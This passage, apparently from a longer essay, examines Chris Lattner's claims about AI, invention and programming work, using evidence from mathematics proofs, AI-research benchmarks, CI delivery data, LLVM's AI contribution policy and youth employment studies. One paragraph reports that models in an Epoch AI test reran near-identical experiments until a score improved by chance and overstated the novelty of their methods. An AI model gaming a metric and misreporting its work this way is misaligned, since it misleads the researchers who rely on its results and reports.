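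Lattner's question about learning and copying soon came up in practice. Simon Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, had identified it as one of the deep questions the project raised. In March he discussed chardet, a Python library that detects how a text file encodes its characters. Its maintainer had used Claude Code to rewrite it so that he could change its licence. He had worked on the old version for more than a decade, and Claude had looked at one of the old files during the rewrite and had very likely learned from the rest in training. Willison did not think the case was easy to settle.

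### The argument about invention

Lattner saw "nothing novel" in CCC, and drew a general conclusion from it about AI and invention. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. LLMs are "distribution followers". They produce solutions near the centre of what they learned from, much as a model can write Shakespearean prose because Shakespeare takes up so much of English literature.
2. AI coding systems do best where success is clear and measurable, because they can try, fail and try again.
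3. Nobody can measure the success of a new abstraction in advance. "There is no test suite for an idea that does not exist," he wrote.
4. Therefore AI automates implementation, and inventing new abstractions remains the work of people.

LLVM is a good example of the third step. When Lattner began it, no test could have shown that its intermediate form would suit Swift and Rust, because neither language existed. Engineers learned how good the abstraction was by building on it for years.

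CCC is weak evidence for the first step, however. As skybrian pointed out on Tildes, the project wasn't meant to invent new compiler techniques. Carlini had asked for a compiler compatible with GCC and had specified one standard kind of intermediate representation. A team of human experts with the same instructions would probably have built something conventional too. CCC shows that agents can carry out a familiar design on a large scale, but not what they would do if asked for an unfamiliar one.

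Lattner's conclusion also goes further than his premises. If nobody can test an abstraction in advance, agents can't improve one by trial and error as they improved CCC. But people can't test one in advance either, and they still invent things by proposing them and using their judgement. A model could also make proposals for people to judge. Lattner's stake in Mojo is relevant here because Mojo was itself a new abstraction.

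### Later evidence from mathematics and AI research

Evidence against the first premise soon came from mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant field, although mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. One would not expect a system that stays near the centre of its training data to combine two distant fields.

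The Unique Games Conjecture is a stronger case. It says, roughly, that a certain problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is enough (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). On 6 October OpenAI released an AI-written proof of it, among 372 mathematical results. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reactions of Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing down an answer with enough redundancy that a few random checks can expose a wrong one. Researchers already had several, including the "long code" and the "short code", and Moshkovitz said the new one was neither of these but "some alien craziness".

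If an expert in the field doesn't recognise the central construction, the model has done more than assemble textbook parts. Lattner's first premise, as he stated it in February, is therefore too strong. His point about measurement still holds, because a proof has the clear success criterion he described. This proof came with a version that the proof checker Lean can verify step by step.

Lean doesn't check whether anyone can follow a proof, though, and Moshkovitz's other messages were about that. She found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. It cited earlier results without explaining why they applied, and she had to ask Astra, OpenAI's own model, to gather some of the main claims from across the text. She still thought there might be a proof based on a more natural code. Correctness alone would not be enough for an abstraction in software, which is only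 useful if other people can understand it and build on it.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI making a similar distinction. He said that Astra was not "building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures". Such work is closer to what Lattner meant by invention, because posing a conjecture requires deciding which question is worth asking.

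AI research offers a more direct comparison with software. In August, the company Prime Intellect reported on agents competing to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agents started from a method that took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 after almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap. But no agent found a fundamentally new method, and the best entries used ingredients similar to those researchers had already published. This is very close to what one would expect from Lattner's first two premises.

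Epoch AI then tested invention more deliberately by giving Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to devise a new training technique (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The target was the improvement that human researchers had recently achieved with SDPO, a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, apparently by adapting older methods, and Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, and made their methods sound newer than they were.

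The result favors Lattner's view, but the comparison was demanding because Epoch AI chose a method that had already succeeded. Many human researchers with the same budget would also have failed to match it. The result also doesn't fit his explanation very well. He expected AI to excel when it had a numerical score to improve, and these agents had one, so a lack of measurement can't explain why they fell short.

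Epoch AI also tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included SDPO. Astra based its entry on a partial version of SDPO and got the best score, while Fable 5.1 tried the method and dropped it after several bad results. Neither matched the original paper. Owen and Bye concluded that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks. In this case, AI had trouble with implementation, the part of the work Lattner thought it was already automating.

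## How the programmer's job changes

At the end of his February 2026 review of the Claude C Compiler, Lattner wrote that if AI makes software much cheaper to implement, the likely result is more software, not fewer programmers. He cited compilers as a precedent. Early programmers wrote assembly by hand, and once they could rely on compilers to produce it, they took on far more ambitious programs and whole industries grew up. He expected AI to have a similar effect, leading to more experiments, more specialised tools and programs for problems that nobody had thought worth automating.

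### More software or fewer programmers

Lattner's forecast depends on the unstated assumption that demand for software will grow faster than output per programmer. Suppose a company has ten programmers who each build one app a year, and AI lets them each build two. The company would need 15 programmers if customers wanted 30 apps a year, but only seven or eight if they wanted 15.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen also note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026) that higher productivity can raise or lower employment in occupations generally, depending partly on how strongly demand responds. The French Treasury (DG Trésor)'s *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) describes the same two opposing effects and concludes that studies can't yet determine which is larger.

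Demand for software has grown fast enough before, when compilers were introduced. But programmers who used compilers still decided everything the program should do. An agent makes some of those decisions itself, such as what counts as a late order if nobody has told it.

Some of Lattner's later remarks suggest a smaller effect in both directions. On the Refactoring Podcast in April 2026, he said that writing code is only a tiny part of producing software, and that most of the work is deciding what to build and dealing with other people. If a team spends 30% of its time writing code, an AI that did all of it instantly would let the team complete only about 43% more work. Demand could plausibly grow by that much, so the programmers would probably keep their jobs, but software wouldn't become cheap enough to create new industries. AI would have to take over much of the deciding as well for that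 to happen, which would put many more jobs at risk.

In April, he also warned against assuming that more software is good in itself. He said that "we want more high quality software" and that more clones of existing programs would not make the world better.

### What Lattner asked of Modular's staff

The February post also set out three expectations for the people who worked at Modular.

Everyone, including people in sales and administration, was to adopt AI aggressively while staying accountable for the results. An engineer had to understand and check AI-written code as thoroughly as handwritten code, and remained responsible for its correctness, design and upkeep. Lattner said on the podcast that this can go wrong when somebody who may not be a professional programmer vibe-codes an exciting demo that is "80 percent of a cool thing". He didn't count that as a success until the code had gone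 into the product in sensible steps, with tests, and in a form the company could support.

This rule limits how much time AI can save. If an agent writes a large change in ten minutes and the engineer needs a day to understand it, the change takes a day.

Second, Lattner expected engineers to spend less effort on mechanical work, such as rewriting code, adapting interfaces and migrating between systems, and more on stating exactly what they want, testing the results and improving the design. If the purchasing app has to switch to a new bank, for example, an agent can change several hundred calls to the bank's software, while the engineer decides what the app should do if the new bank takes a minute to confirm a charge.

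Lattner already worked this way. When he deliberately changed how a program behaved, he had AI update the affected tests while he wrote the summary for reviewers. The tools had become much more reliable since November and he enjoyed his work more, but he still put his productivity gain at 10 to 15%. He thought less experienced programmers gained far more. He was also frustrated that AI had taken the easy, satisfying parts of the job, so that he now spent most of his time on "the thorniest problems".

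Third, he expected staff to invest in documentation, clear interfaces and a community of outside developers. He argued that AI amplifies a codebase's existing structure, so a well-documented system becomes easier to extend and a messy one gets worse faster. In April he described a documentation system that Modular hadn't yet had time to build. Every directory would have a file explaining its purpose, and an architecture document would cover the whole codebase. AI would draft about 80% of this, people would correct it, and AI would check weekly for outdated passages. An agent could then learn what the designers intended as well as what the code currently does.

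The advice about community also suited Modular's business, which needed outside developers to adopt Mojo. The case for documentation is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone using Modular's products.

Lattner said that "everybody is now a manager", even someone fresh out of university. He meant that people who direct agents have to ask what they are trying to achieve, how best to do it and how easy the result will be to maintain. This includes deciding when to accept technical debt. Modular's engineers disliked it so much that he sometimes had to argue for it, on the grounds that a shortcut can be the right way to unblock other work if the team fixes it later.

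The comparison with management is imperfect. A manager can leave a decision to an experienced colleague and hold that colleague responsible for it. Under Lattner's first rule, engineers can't pass any responsibility to an agent, so they have to check far more than most managers do.

He didn't claim that Modular had mastered any of this. Some of his staff were struggling more than others, and he thought it would take a year or two to see which companies' approaches worked.

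### Faster coding puts pressure on testing

Lattner expected the stages of software development to stay much the same, but said that speeding up one stage puts pressure on the others. Suppose a change takes four hours to write and one hour to test and review. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, a programmer can produce changes four times as fast, and reviewers and test machines have to handle them all.

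He was particularly concerned about slow continuous integration (CI), the automated system that builds and tests each proposed change. He said CI used to take days at TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework. He thought teams should have had fast CI and good tests anyway, and that AI makes going without them a bigger problem.

In his February post, Lattner cited a report from CircleCI, which sells continuous integration services, to show that the gap between teams had widened. He wrote that the top 5% of teams had nearly doubled their output in a year while the bottom half stagnated, and that the most productive team of 2025 had about ten times the throughput of the top team of 2024.

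These figures match those in CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026), but CircleCI measured "throughput", the number of workflows (automated sequences of build and test steps) run each day, rather than output. Throughput for the top 5% rose from 6.8 to 13.4. Failed runs count the same as successful ones, and a one-line correction can count as much as a major feature. Civil engineering and utilities had the highest typical throughput of any industry, which CircleCI attributed to their many small, predictable workflows. The tenfold increase comes from a single team with about 136,000 runs a day, more than four times the second-place team's number.

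It also matters where the runs take place. Programmers usually develop a change on a feature branch, a separate copy of the code, and then merge it into the main branch, the shared version that leads to a release. Bowley, in *More code, less delivery*, argues that only the main branch gives a meaningful measure of throughput. CircleCI's figures for growth over the year look very different there:

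| Teams | All branches | Feature branches | Main branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | +4% | +15% | −7% |
| Top 10% | +47% | +49% | +1% |
| Top 5% | +97% | +85% | +26% |

The top 5% of teams increased their activity on the main branch by about a quarter, while the typical team's activity there fell. Only 70.8% of main-branch runs succeeded, the lowest share in more than five years. The data supports Lattner's point about pressure on testing more strongly than it supports the productivity gap he cited it to show.

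Even that evidence has weaknesses. The data come from September 2025, before the improvement in tools that Lattner noticed. CircleCI attributed the changes to AI but described no measure of how much each team used it, and it used the report to promote its own product as the remedy.

CircleCI's *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery Report* (2026) found that the success rate on the main branch had recovered to 76.7%, and that the typical team's throughput there was level with a year earlier. The top 5% had nine times the median throughput on that branch, up from eight times. But in the 20 busiest organisations, about a third of pipelines were started by schedules and other triggers, not by a programmer submitting code. A team can therefore raise its throughput by adding nightly checks, without shipping anything more.

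### Open-source maintainers

Lattner was more worried about open-source projects, where anyone can submit a change and a small group of maintainers, often volunteers, must review it. He is on the board of the foundation that supports LLVM. On the podcast he said that low-quality AI contributions were overwhelming many maintainers. Contributors can now produce changes with very little work, so maintainers have more to review, and each review takes as much work as before.

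He feared newcomers would suffer most. Maintainers have traditionally spent time on beginners' code because some beginners later become maintainers. If they are busy with machine-written submissions, they have less time for people who want to learn, and the project may eventually run short of maintainers. He thought projects would find better processes, though he didn't know what these would be.

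LLVM had already adopted a human-in-the-loop policy in January. The project reported in the accompanying note, *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, that AI-assisted nuisance contributions had risen during 2025. The rules came out of community discussions and meetings of the project's governing groups and are not Lattner's personal position.

LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy* lets contributors use any tool, but they must read and review everything an LLM produces before asking others to review it. They must also label substantial AI-generated content and be able to answer questions about their work. Agents may not act in the project's online spaces without human approval. The guiding rule is that a contribution should be worth more to the project than the effort of reviewing it, and maintainers can label contributions that fail this test "extractive".

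The policy also forbids using AI on issues marked "good first issue". These are usually small, unimportant bugs that an agent could probably fix in minutes, but LLVM keeps them so that newcomers can learn the codebase. Maintainers used to review almost anything a newcomer sent because the effort of writing it showed genuine interest. AI has made that signal much less reliable, and the ban is an attempt to restore it.

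The rules depend heavily on honesty, since a maintainer can't see whether someone read the code before submitting it. Maintainers can partly check by asking questions during review, but that takes up the time the policy is meant to save. In November, Shah and Oram (2026) wrote in *When AI Can Code, What Is Left for Programmers to Do?* that maintainers were still complaining about the burden.

### Junior engineers and the job market

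Lattner said in April that Modular was hiring new graduates and interns while many other firms had stopped. He valued their familiarity with AI tools, which some experienced engineers used less well, and he thought good teams needed people at every level. He was more hopeful than in October 2025, when he warned that vibe coding could stop graduates from developing, but the two views are compatible. In April he predicted that people who are curious and want to learn would progress quickly, and that those who refuse to use new tools would fall behind.

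Modular had almost 200 people, and Lattner said it had too few to solve all its interesting problems. Its hiring is therefore weak evidence about graduates' prospects elsewhere.

So far, studies of the wider job market have found no large overall loss of jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the American payroll company ADP, which cover between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. Employment at the firms in these records grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. In France, *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that total employment at firms using AI intensively didn't differ significantly from that at other firms. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment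 generally grew whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI.

Young workers have done worse. In the ADP data, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the more exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Companies have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. The French study also found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put this at 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

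It is much less clear that AI caused this. Among 22- to 25-year-olds in the American data, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation cuts that to about nine points. Adjusting also for interest rates and remote work gives an estimate of eight points, which is statistically compatible with no effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that education may be part of how AI affects jobs, in which case these adjustments would hide a real effect, but they don't claim to have shown causation.

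A November 2026 Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring in Canada, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a broader cause.

Most of these figures cover many occupations, and the American gap remains when programmers and other computer workers are excluded. The closest evidence on programmers comes from Mehdi and Frenette's study, as summarised in redim.ca's *Studying computer science in Canada*. Employment in coding-intensive occupations grew overall between November 2022 and December 2025, but mainly among people aged 30 to 49, and it stagnated among coders under 30.

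Lattner's forecast could therefore be right for programmers as a whole even if beginners do badly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment had declined in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in those that rely on knowledge from practice. If AI makes judgement more valuable, as Lattner argued, it favours people who have had years to develop theirs. A company can save money by hiring only these people, but if most companies do this, few beginners will get the experience that those companies will later look for.

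Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in a year, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, according to National Student Clearinghouse data from October 2026 reported by Business Standard. Students seem to expect a weaker job market, and they may be wrong. Most of those who enrolled this autumn will graduate around 2030, and if demand for programmers has recovered by then, employers may have too few graduates to hire.

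### If AI takes over design as well

All of Lattner's advice assumes that people will remain better than AI at deciding what to build and how to design it. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expects that advantage to disappear soon. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, reports that all its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

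If they are right, engineers who move from coding to design will gain only a year or two before AI is better at design too. More demand for software wouldn't save their jobs either, because companies could meet it by running more agents. People might still decide what software they want and take legal responsibility for it, but that wouldn't necessarily require many programmers.

The group's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. That is relevant, but an assistant can greatly speed up researchers without being able to choose their next idea. In Epoch AI's October test, the models that hadn't seen the target method fell far short of it. But coding agents have improved much faster than Lattner's description of them as fancy autocomplete would have suggested. In April he said he was "very skeptical" that a future model would produce perfect contributions,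 and he didn't believe that programmers would be out of a job. He didn't say when he expected to know.

The software developer Simon Willison still held a view close to Lattner's in November. In *Lenny's Podcast*, Willison (2026) listed engineers' responsibilities, including knowing what is possible, choosing between trade-offs and making software fast and secure. He thought only typing out the code was fading away. His engineering skills let him work so quickly with agents, and he had trouble imagining a non-specialist using them to make software good enough for other people.

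Willison had earlier predicted that mid-career engineers would be in the most trouble, but he was no longer sure and thought it might be juniors. By his own account, he learned to direct agents by first programming for years without them. Juniors starting now will have to acquire the same judgement some other way, which may explain his change of view.
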